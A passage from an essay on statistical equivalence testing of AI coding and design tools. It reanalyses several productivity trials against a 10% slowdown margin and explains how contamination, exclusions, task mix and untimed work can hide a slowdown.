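This margin is only an illustration, and applying it to published results doesn't guard against choosing a margin to suit them, as setting one in advance would. But it shows how large a slowdown each trial ruled out. The 90% intervals are approximate because the papers give only 95% intervals, standard errors or p-values.

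### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, received a flat fee, and was told to finish as fast as possible.

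The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. This difference was not significant (p = .391). On a quiz about the library straight afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the control group 67%, a significant difference (p = .01).

The paper prints no interval for the difference in time, but we can reconstruct one from the rounded averages and the p-value:

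- difference: 23 − 25 = −2 minutes
- standard error: with 52 people, p = .391 corresponds to a t statistic of about 0.87, so the standard error is 2 / 0.87 = 2.3 minutes
- 90% confidence interval: −2 ± 1.68 × 2.3, or about −5.9 to +1.9 minutes

The interval excludes a 10% slowdown, which would be 2.5 minutes (one-sided p of about 0.03). The trial does not show equivalence, because AI could also have saved almost a quarter of the control group's time. At the stricter 2.5% error rate, the trial narrowly fails to rule out a 10% slowdown, since the upper end of the 95% interval is about +2.6 minutes.

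The rounding adds some doubt. If the unrounded averages differed by more than 2 minutes, the same p-value would imply a larger standard error and a wider interval. If they differed by more than about 2.7 minutes, even the 90% interval would include a 2.5-minute slowdown.

The paper's discussion also gives the control group's time as 23 minutes, which conflicts with Anthropic's figure of 25 unless the 23 is a median. The paper's breakdown of the AI group fits Anthropic's figure for that group. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns of use, and the average time across those patterns, weighted by the number of people in each, is 23.5 minutes.

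The trial was too small to show equivalence within 10%, whatever its result, because the margin extends only about 1.1 standard errors on each side of zero. It would have needed about 190 people per group for 80% power. Shen and Tamkin had chosen the sample size to detect a large difference in quiz scores. Ruling out a slowdown of more than 10% also took some luck, because the AI group had to be at least 1.4 minutes faster, which would happen only about 28% of the time if AI made no difference.

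The time limit probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Four of the 26 people in the control group had not finished the second task after 35 minutes, while everyone in the AI group had. Whether the researchers counted those four as taking 35 minutes or left them out, the control group's average would be too low. If the researchers counted 35 minutes for each of the four, but each needed 45, the control group's true average would be about 1.5 minutes higher, and AI's advantage would grow from 2 minutes to 3.5. This bias makes it safer to conclude that AI did not cause a large slowdown, but it would have made a finding of equivalence less trustworthy.

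Shen and Tamkin accurately write that their results "do not conclusively find a speed up or slow down". Elsewhere they try to explain "the lack of AI productivity improvement" by pointing to the time some people spent composing questions, up to 11 minutes in total. But the data are compatible with AI saving several minutes, so AI may have improved productivity.

Individual times varied with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 19.5 minutes, and the four who repeatedly asked it to check and fix their code averaged 31. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for repeated checks may have been struggling more.

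### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR's first trial is the best-known evidence that AI can slow people down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

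The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. To convert this to a 90% interval, we can work with logarithms of the time ratios:

- the ends of the 95% interval are ln 1.02 = 0.020 and ln 1.39 = 0.329
- the standard error is therefore (0.329 − 0.020) / 3.92 = 0.079
- the 90% interval is ln 1.19 ± 1.645 × 0.079, or 0.044 to 0.304, which is a slowdown of about 4% to 36%

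AI therefore slowed these developers down, although the alternative clustering adjustment in *Counting the Bandages* gives an interval that just includes zero. The trial does not show that the slowdown was larger than 10%, because the estimate is only one standard error above 10% on the log scale, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.16.

The estimate also depends on a large statistical adjustment. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, partly because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be ones the developers had expected to take longer. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using forecasts that the developers had made before the random assignment. The correction was reasonable, but it moved the estimate by 15 percentage points, more than the 10% margin. Researchers who plan to test a margin should also specify their adjustments in advance, because otherwise they could choose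 the ones that make the tool pass the test.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they had to prompt the AI, wait for it and review its output, which may be where the extra time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they presumably needed less help. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

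The first phase of *Echoes of AI* gives some support for that. Borg and colleagues found that the median time for work on the small recipe website was 30.7% shorter among developers who used AI, although these developers had chosen to use it. Better tools are unlikely to explain why this result is more favourable than METR's, because the experiment took place before METR's trial.

### METR's second experiment

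METR began another experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. By then, more developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 participants included 10 from the first trial, and they completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports two estimates:

- for the 10 returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% interval −38% to +9%)
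- for the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (−15% to +9%)

Neither difference is significant. The 90% intervals are about −35% to +4% for the returning developers and −13% to +7% for the new ones. Both exclude a 10% slowdown but extend below −10%, so neither result shows equivalence within the 10% margin. The 95% intervals both end at about +9%, even though the estimates are far apart, because the estimate for the returning developers is less than half as precise. With only 10 returning developers, another method of allowing for clustering might push their upper end above 10%.

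The two groups contain different people, so we can combine their results by weighting each by 1 / (standard error)² on the log scale. This gives a time saving of about 6%, with a 90% interval for the change in task time from −15% to +3%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) also estimates a 6% saving from the full published data. For the tasks in the experiment, the combined result rules out a slowdown of 5% or more.

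METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the effect of current AI tools, mainly because of which developers and tasks are missing. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

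Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the times recorded without AI are too short.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much time AI saved. If so, AI was even less likely to have slowed these developers down by 10%. But the same bias would seriously undermine a claim of equivalence. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the remaining tasks may show almost no difference. A larger experiment with the same bias could then pass TOST even though AI saves a great deal of time in ordinary work.

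Nobody knows how large the bias is. TFD estimates a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. It calculates that the overall saving would be about 20% if half of all tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings. TFD presents this only as a rough illustration and gives no intervals. The one-hour threshold was chosen partly because it made the contrast larger.

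Agents also make it harder to say how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 60 minutes in between while the developer does something else. The task took 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 80 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, the time ratio is either 0.4 or 1.6. An employer paying for labour would care more about the 20 minutes, and a customer waiting for an urgent repair would care more about the 80. Some of METR's participants found it hard to report their time for this reason. Researchers need to decide how to count time in such cases before a trial starts, because the decision can change the ratio by far more than a 10% margin.

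### Designers and product managers

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested Figma Make, which edits designs in response to written instructions. All four authors work for Figma, the company that sells it, although an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan software products but do not usually design them, tried to make three changes to a social media app:

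1. convert the app to dark mode
2. add an option to a settings menu
3. create a panel of comments that opens when the user clicks an icon

Half of the participants in each profession used Figma Make, and the other half edited the designs by hand. Moderators stopped the timer only after checking that the design matched a reference image, which avoids the uncertainty of self-reported times.

Among people who finished the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time. They saved an average of 10 minutes 30 seconds, with a standard error of 3 minutes 18 seconds, so the 90% interval for the saving runs from about 10% to about 30%. The data exclude any slowdown in average time across the whole sample.

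The dark-mode task was the only one without a significant difference for the whole sample. AI saved 56 seconds on average, with a standard error of 61 seconds, and the 90% interval runs from about 2 minutes 36 seconds faster with AI to 44 seconds slower. The task took roughly 12 minutes without AI, so a 10% slowdown would be about 70 seconds, which is outside the interval.

That average combines opposite results for the two professions. AI saved product managers 3 minutes 13 seconds but slowed designers down by 1 minute 21 seconds. Neither result is significant alone, but they differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which is more than chance would easily produce. For designers, the 90% interval runs from 28 seconds faster to 3 minutes 10 seconds slower, or about −6% to +41% of their time without AI. The data for the whole sample rule out a 10% slowdown on this task, but a manager of professional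 designers could not rely on that result.

The paper reports two estimates of the total time AI saved designers across the three tasks. One statistical model estimates a saving of 7 minutes 30 seconds, which is just significant (p = .049). Another estimates a saving of 3 minutes 3 seconds, which is not significant. Both models' 90% intervals exclude a 10% slowdown, which would be a little over 4 minutes. The interval ends at a saving of 1 minute 13 seconds in the first model and a slowdown of 3 minutes 7 seconds in the second.

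Leaving out unfinished tasks may have hidden part of the saving, especially for product managers. Only 56% of them finished the comments panel, and AI raised their chance of finishing by 38 percentage points. The control group's average therefore mainly covers the people who were best at the task, while the AI group's also includes people who might not have finished without help. Nearly all the designers finished the first two tasks, so this problem hardly affects their dark-mode result.

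### The results against a 10% margin

All the differences in the table are AI minus control, as a percentage of the time without AI.

| Trial | Difference | Approximate 90% interval | Rules out a 10% slowdown? | Equivalent within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | −8% | −24% to +8% | Yes | No |
| METR, early 2025 | +19% | +4% to +36% | No | No |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −35% to +4% | Yes | No |
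| METR, late 2025, new developers | −4% | −13% to +7% | Yes | No |
| Stewart and colleagues, all tasks | −20% | −30% to −10% | Yes | No |
| Stewart and colleagues, dark mode | −8% | −22% to +6% | Yes | No |
| Stewart and colleagues, dark mode, designers only | +17% | −6% to +41% | No | No |

None of the results shows equivalence. The overall design result fails to because AI clearly saved time. Most of the others fail to because AI might have saved a lot of time, which is consistent with the claim that it does not slow people down. A 10% slowdown remains possible only in METR's early-2025 trial and the designers' dark-mode task.

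Five of the seven differences are not significant. Of these five, only the designers' dark-mode task has data compatible with a 10% slowdown, but the p-values alone would not distinguish it from the other four. Its p-value is about .22, which is lower than those for Shen and Tamkin's trial and METR's new developers.

Readers who prefer another margin can compare it with the upper end of each interval. With a 5% margin, only the result for METR's returning developers and the overall design result would still pass.

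### Why a verdict does not carry over to the next tool

A confidence interval does not account for changes in the tool. METR's two experiments suggest how large such changes can be. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 in the first trial and 0.82 for the developers who returned for the second, a fall of 31%. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. The estimated fall is about three times a 10% equivalence margin, and the second experiment started only about two months after the first ended.

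Better tools probably explain some of the improvement, and METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Task selection is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it probably made AI look worse in the second experiment. But METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

A tool's effect on time can change quickly because it is the net result of several larger effects. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 25 minutes less writing code but 5 minutes writing prompts, 5 waiting and 15 checking the output, so the task still takes 60 minutes. If a new version makes fewer mistakes and checking takes only 8 minutes, the task takes 53 minutes, or 12% less. If a different version writes much more code and checking takes 25 minutes, the task takes 70 minutes, or 17% more. Even a precise finding of equivalence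 for the original version would be weak evidence about the other two. The design of the software around the model can also matter, which is why Meta changed how its tool displayed suggested fixes to code reviewers.

An old result is weaker evidence about newer tools, and we can roughly estimate how much weaker. For METR's new developers, a flat prior gives a probability of about 98% that AI did not slow them down by 10% or more. Suppose the effect on log time changes between generations of tools with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is as likely to get worse as better. The probability then falls to about 74% for the next generation. It would be higher for someone who expects newer tools to be better.

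The work also changes as people adopt AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One likely reason is that people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that they would not have considered worth doing by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard. A trial based on tasks from before such tools existed may therefore no longer represent how people spend their day.

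Being three times as fast corresponds to a time ratio of 0.33, a far larger saving than any estimate in the table. Some of the gap may be due to exaggeration, since the developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. But apart from METR's own, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Survey respondents were therefore generally describing better tools than most of the experiments tested, so it is hard to tell how much people exaggerate.

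New trials would settle the matter, but they become harder to run as AI saves more time, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and it has also looked for evidence that needs no control group. In *Notes*, a collection of its informal research, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's work with Claude Code to try to estimate the largest plausible time savings.

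A trial can also compare two AI tools. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speedup. Recruitment should be easier with this design because nobody has to work without AI, but the result cannot show how either model compares with unaided work.

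Researchers could link such a comparison to an earlier trial that did include unaided work by multiplying the two time ratios. Both trials would need to involve similar people and tasks, and the combined estimate would be less certain than either one alone. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.08 on the log scale, about the same as in METR's first trial, the combined standard error would be √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.113. To rule out a 10% slowdown at the 5% level, the combined estimate would need to be a saving of at least 9%, compared with about 4% for a single trial of the same precision. Each additional trial in the chain would increase the saving needed.

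## Why a study can pass the test and still hide a slowdown

The 5% error rate of an equivalence or non-inferiority test covers only errors due to chance. That rate holds only if one group worked with AI, the other worked without it, and the recorded time included all the work. If any of these conditions isn't met, a tool that slows people down by more than the margin can pass far more than 5% of the time. A larger trial doesn't fix this and can make a false pass more likely.

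### How careless research can favour the claim

If participants in a trial ignore their instructions, a real difference between the groups may not show up. Researchers looking for a difference therefore have good reason to run the trial carefully, but those who hope to find no meaningful slowdown can benefit from this error. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), they may have "a much weaker stimulus" to prevent errors that make the groups look alike.

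Errors that shrink the measured difference between the groups can help a study pass an equivalence test despite a real slowdown. They move the confidence interval towards zero without making it much wider, and no equivalence test protects against them. Random timing mistakes, by contrast, widen the interval, so a trial with many of them will probably fail.

Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. This differs from power, which researchers usually calculate from the number of people and the variation in their times, assuming that the tool's full effect will appear in the data. A trial with a calculated power of 99% can have poor assay sensitivity if half the control group uses AI.

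A trial that finds no difference may have been unable to detect a slowdown. This doubt doesn't apply to METR's first trial, which found one. The EMA warns that doubts about assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a real difference, can make an equivalence result impossible to interpret. It wants researchers to plan in advance how they will assess that ability.

### When the control group uses AI

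Shen and Tamkin ran into contamination before their main trial of programmers learning a new library. In their first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of the control group used AI anyway. Some admitted it, and the coding platform's records showed people copying the instructions and pasting in code. In the second pilot, with 107 people, about 25% of the control group used AI despite stricter warnings. The true shares may have been higher, because the records would not have revealed someone who read an AI's answer on a phone and typed it in.

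The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. In two further pilots of 20 people each, the recordings showed no AI use in the control group.

To see how much contamination matters, suppose AI truly adds 15%, or 4.5 minutes, to a 30-minute task. If 35% of the control group secretly uses AI and slows down just as much, the averages are:

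- AI group: 34.5 minutes
- control group: 0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 34.5 = 31.6 minutes

The apparent slowdown is 2.9 minutes, just inside a 3-minute margin. With geometric means, the time ratio is 1.15^0.65 = 1.095, so the slowdown is 9.5%, just inside a 10% margin.

People in the AI group who don't use the tool shrink the difference in the same way. If 35% of them worked unaided and every control followed the rules, the AI group would average 32.9 minutes against 30, and the apparent slowdown would again be 2.9 minutes. When both problems occur, they add up:

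apparent difference = true difference × (1 − share of controls using AI − share of AI group not using it)

The table shows how often a tool that truly adds 4.5 minutes would pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-minute margin, a 5% error rate and a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| Controls using AI | AI group not using it | Apparent slowdown | Passes with 200 per group | Passes with 5,000 per group |
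|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.5 min | 0.1% | almost never |
| 25% | 0% | 3.4 min | 2% | almost never |
| 35% | 0% | 2.9 min | 6% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% | 2.5 min | 13% | 84% |
| 35% | 20% | 2.0 min | 25% | 99.9% |

In the last two rows, a tool that should fail usually passes in the larger trial, because the trial measures the diluted difference precisely and that difference is inside the margin.

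The formula assumes that AI slows everyone equally. But the controls who use AI may differ from the other participants, and because they would use it in either group, the trial can't measure its effect on them. If AI adds 9 minutes for that 35% and 2 minutes for everyone else, the true average slowdown is about 4.5 minutes, but the trial shows only 1.3. If AI instead helps only the people who would use it in either group, the trial will make the tool look slower than it is.

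Contamination can also be indirect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with teammates in the control group. Researchers can reduce this by assigning whole teams to work with or without AI, but they will then need more participants.

If AI saves time, contamination shrinks the measured saving. That makes non-inferiority harder to show, so it cannot lead to a false claim that AI is not slower, though it can still lead to one of equivalence. Since nobody knows beforehand which way the effect goes, the EMA expects researchers to choose methods that would be safe if the new treatment were worse.

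### Analysing people as assigned or as they behaved

When some people ignore their assignment, researchers can either compare everyone by assigned group (intention-to-treat analysis) or compare only the people who followed the rules (per-protocol analysis).

*Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* explains that the first method's estimate tends to move towards zero when people switch to the other group's treatment. For that reason, researchers running non-inferiority trials traditionally gave more weight to per-protocol analysis, according to *Superiority and non-inferiority*.

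Excluding people because of their behaviour creates a different problem. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains, and these exclusions can undo that. Suppose AI adds 2 minutes for 80% of the AI group and 14.5 minutes for the other 20%, an average of 4.5. If the second group gives up on the tool in frustration and the researchers exclude them, the measured slowdown falls to 2 minutes because the analysis covers only the people who coped well with AI.

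*Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis* (Bai, Komorowski and colleagues, 2021) reviewed antibiotic trials and concluded that intention-to-treat may be the stricter method. The EMA now advises against using per-protocol analysis by default.

Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis, plus an estimate of the effect on people who use AI only when assigned to it. In the simplest version, researchers divide the difference in time between the groups by the difference in their rates of AI use. With 35% contamination, that gives 2.925 / 0.65 = 4.5 minutes, the true slowdown. The method assumes that the assignment affects people's time only through their use of AI, and that nobody uses AI only when assigned not to.

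The correction also widens the confidence interval. The large office trial passed with a 90% interval of −1.05 to +2.25 minutes. If 35% of its control group had used AI, the corrected interval would be about −1.6 to +3.5, and the trial would no longer rule out a 3-minute slowdown.

Whether non-use is a problem depends on the decision being made. A company that will let staff choose whether to use a tool needs to know the effect of offering it. If 35% ignore the tool, the average slowdown across all staff is 2.9 minutes. But if managers later make the tool compulsory, the average slowdown rises to 4.5 minutes and the trial's conclusion no longer applies.

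If staff already use free chatbots, a company deciding whether to buy a new tool may be right to compare it with a control group that uses them too. But that comparison can't show whether AI slows people down relative to working unaided.

The correction works only if researchers know who used AI. Kelly and colleagues suggest tracking use with activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings, and defining compliance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. Asking people afterwards is less reliable, since those who broke the rules have a reason to hide it.

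### Slower on easy tasks, faster on difficult ones

Even if everyone follows the rules, an average can hide a slowdown on part of the work. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, published in May 2026, covers three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. In the second study, 1,001 people each did four short tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. Each of the 12 kinds of task had an easy and a difficult version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or naming five.

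The paper gives average times for all tasks and for the easy ones. The figures below for the difficult tasks follow from those averages if people did equal numbers of easy and difficult tasks.

| Tasks | Alone | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.2 s | 70.2 s | +10.0 s (+17%) |
| Difficult (implied) | 127.2 s | 102.2 s | −25.0 s (−20%) |
| All | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | −7.5 s (−8%) |

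AI made the easy tasks 17% slower (p < .05), but the overall difference was not significant (p = .07). The paper's statistical model estimates an overall saving of 6.2 seconds, and the p-value implies a 95% interval from about 13 seconds faster to half a second slower. The study would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of only 1%, despite the slowdown on easy tasks.

The average effect depends on the mix of tasks. With these figures, AI would slow people down on average if more than about 71% of their tasks were easy. An office where people mostly ask AI simple questions could lose time with a tool that passed a trial with a balanced mix of tasks.

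Dividing the tasks by difficulty doesn't completely separate the speedups from the slowdowns. AI significantly shortened six of the 24 tasks and significantly lengthened five, whereas chance would produce about one significant result across all 24. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 57 seconds on finding five synonyms for "enjoy". But on one of the "difficult" tasks, naming the colour made by mixing six others, it added 41 seconds.

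Some of these differences may come from the study's rules. People in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even for a sum such as 27 + 56 that many would normally do in their heads. That probably made AI look slower on easy tasks than it would be if people could choose whether to use it. However, people could choose in the first study, and they still used AI on 38% of easy tasks. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting for people working alone. On tasks such as editing a long passage, where AI saved 81 seconds, part of the saving may be time that people working alone spent retyping text.

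Small changes to a task can also affect the result. In Shen and Tamkin's fourth pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster (p = .03). The recordings showed several people in the control group struggling with basic Python syntax unrelated to the new library. The researchers added syntax hints, which made sense in a study of learning, and the main trial found no significant difference in time. The pilot was very small, so chance may explain part of the change.

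### Testing each type of task

Researchers can claim that AI does not slow people down by 10% or more on any type of task only if a separate non-inferiority test passes for each type. As with TOST, the error rate needs no correction, but the study needs many more people because each extra test is another chance to fail.

If log times have a standard deviation of 0.6 and AI makes no difference, a single overall test needs about 490 people per group for 80% power. To have an 80% chance of passing on both of two task types, researchers need about 660 timed tasks per group for each type, or roughly 2,660 in total, compared with 980 for the overall test. With 24 types, they need about 61,000 in total. These figures treat every timed task as independent. It is more realistic to define a few broad types in advance, based on where AI seems most likely to slow people down.

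Researchers often test instead whether the effect of AI differs significantly between types, which is called testing for an interaction. Kelly and colleagues note that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Each type has half the data, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. A non-significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that AI affects all types equally.

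### Why users' impressions cannot fill the gap

*The efficiency-gain illusion* gives little reason to expect users to notice if AI slowed them down on some tasks. The researchers asked 600 people, 307 of whom also took part in the timed experiment, to read the tasks and predict how long they would take. On average, they expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, more than seven times the actual saving of 7.5 seconds.

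Almost all the error was in participants' predictions about AI. They expected tasks to take 43.3 seconds with AI, half the actual time. They expected tasks to take 99 seconds when working alone, and the actual time was 93.7. The paper calls people "well-calibrated" about their own speed because that second difference was not significant (p = .08), but this makes the common mistake of treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference. Still, the 90% interval for the overestimate runs from almost zero to about 10 seconds, so the error was small compared with the 43-second error about AI.

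These were predictions, and people might judge better after using the tool. The third study timed 592 people on simple tasks after different kinds of practice. Those who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had practised alone. The AI group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The study covered a single session, so it doesn't show the effect of months of use. But METR's experienced developers also misjudged their speed after finishing their tasks.

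### Time that the clock misses

A trial can miss a slowdown if it doesn't time the whole task. In the second study, people with AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds on their prompts and 37.6 seconds dealing with the answers. If the researchers had started timing only after the prompting, AI would have seemed to cut the time by 60% instead of 8%.

Checking and repairs can come much later and fall to someone else. Suppose a report takes 28 minutes with AI and 30 without, but one in five AI-assisted reports later needs 30 minutes of repair, compared with one in 20 of the others. The full times are:

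- with AI: 28 + 0.20 × 30 = 34 minutes
- without AI: 30 + 0.05 × 30 = 31.5 minutes

The first person finishes 7% sooner, but the whole job takes 8% longer. "Echoes of AI" looked for this kind of slowdown by timing the developers who inherited the code, but its result was inconclusive. Most trials stop timing when the first person finishes. Researchers can instead keep timing until someone accepts the work, then log any repairs for a fixed period.

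A study that times only one task can miss a slowdown on later ones. In Shen and Tamkin's main trial, the AI group learned less about the new library, which might slow them down the next time they need it.

### Judging time and quality together

A study that compares only completion times can miss a slowdown if AI makes the work worse. Suppose people write 100 reports at 30 minutes each, with or without AI, but 95 are usable without AI and only 85 with it. Each usable report then takes 31.6 minutes without AI and 35.3 with it, which is 12% longer. Conversely, extra time can be worthwhile, as it may have been for the physicians whose management decisions improved with GPT-4.

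One solution is to require the tool to be non-inferior on both time and quality, each with its own margin. Again, the error rate needs no correction. For the large office trial, suppose graders score each piece of work out of 100, the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the quality margin is 5 points. If AI changes neither time nor quality, the tool has about a 91% chance of passing the time test and about a 95% chance of passing the quality test. If the two results are independent, its chance of passing both is about 87%.

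Under a joint criterion, better work cannot make up for lost time, so a tool like GPT-4 in the management trial could fail it and still be worth using. Researchers who want to allow this trade-off can combine time and quality into one measure, such as minutes per usable report. Kelly and colleagues would accept a combined measure if researchers justify the weights and register them before the trial. Otherwise, researchers could choose weights that favour the tool after seeing the results.

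Either approach needs fair grading. Kelly and colleagues recommend scoring both groups by the same rules and using graders who do not know which work involved AI. If graders are more lenient towards fluent AI-assisted writing, their scores could hide a real loss of quality.

### Adding a delay of known size

The most direct test of assay sensitivity is to include something known to cause a slowdown and see whether the trial detects it. The FDA recommends this approach for side effects, saying that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular harm should ordinarily include another treatment that does.

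Trials that test whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity, work this way. Regulators worry about increases of around 5 milliseconds, so researchers give some participants a drug with a known effect on the interval. The FDA expects the trial to detect a significant increase of about the usual size from that drug. A drug with a very large effect is a poor check, because a trial could detect that effect and still miss an increase of 5 milliseconds.

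A trial of an AI tool could include a third group whose version of the tool waits an extra 3 minutes before its first answer. With 200 people per group and a one-sided 5% test, researchers would have about a 91% chance of detecting the difference between the delayed and normal versions. They should also check the size of that difference. If the 3-minute delay adds only 2 minutes to the recorded time, perhaps a third of the people are not using the tool, the timer is missing some of the wait, or people are working on other parts of the task while they wait.

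This check compares two groups with AI, so it cannot reveal whether the control group used AI too. To detect that, researchers need logs, recordings, or a task on which people are already known to be slower with AI than alone. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, AI added 35 seconds to naming the colour made by mixing white and black. If a new trial used the same tool and found a much smaller gap on that task, one possible reason would be that the control group used AI. With a newer tool, the gap might have shrunk because the AI answers faster.
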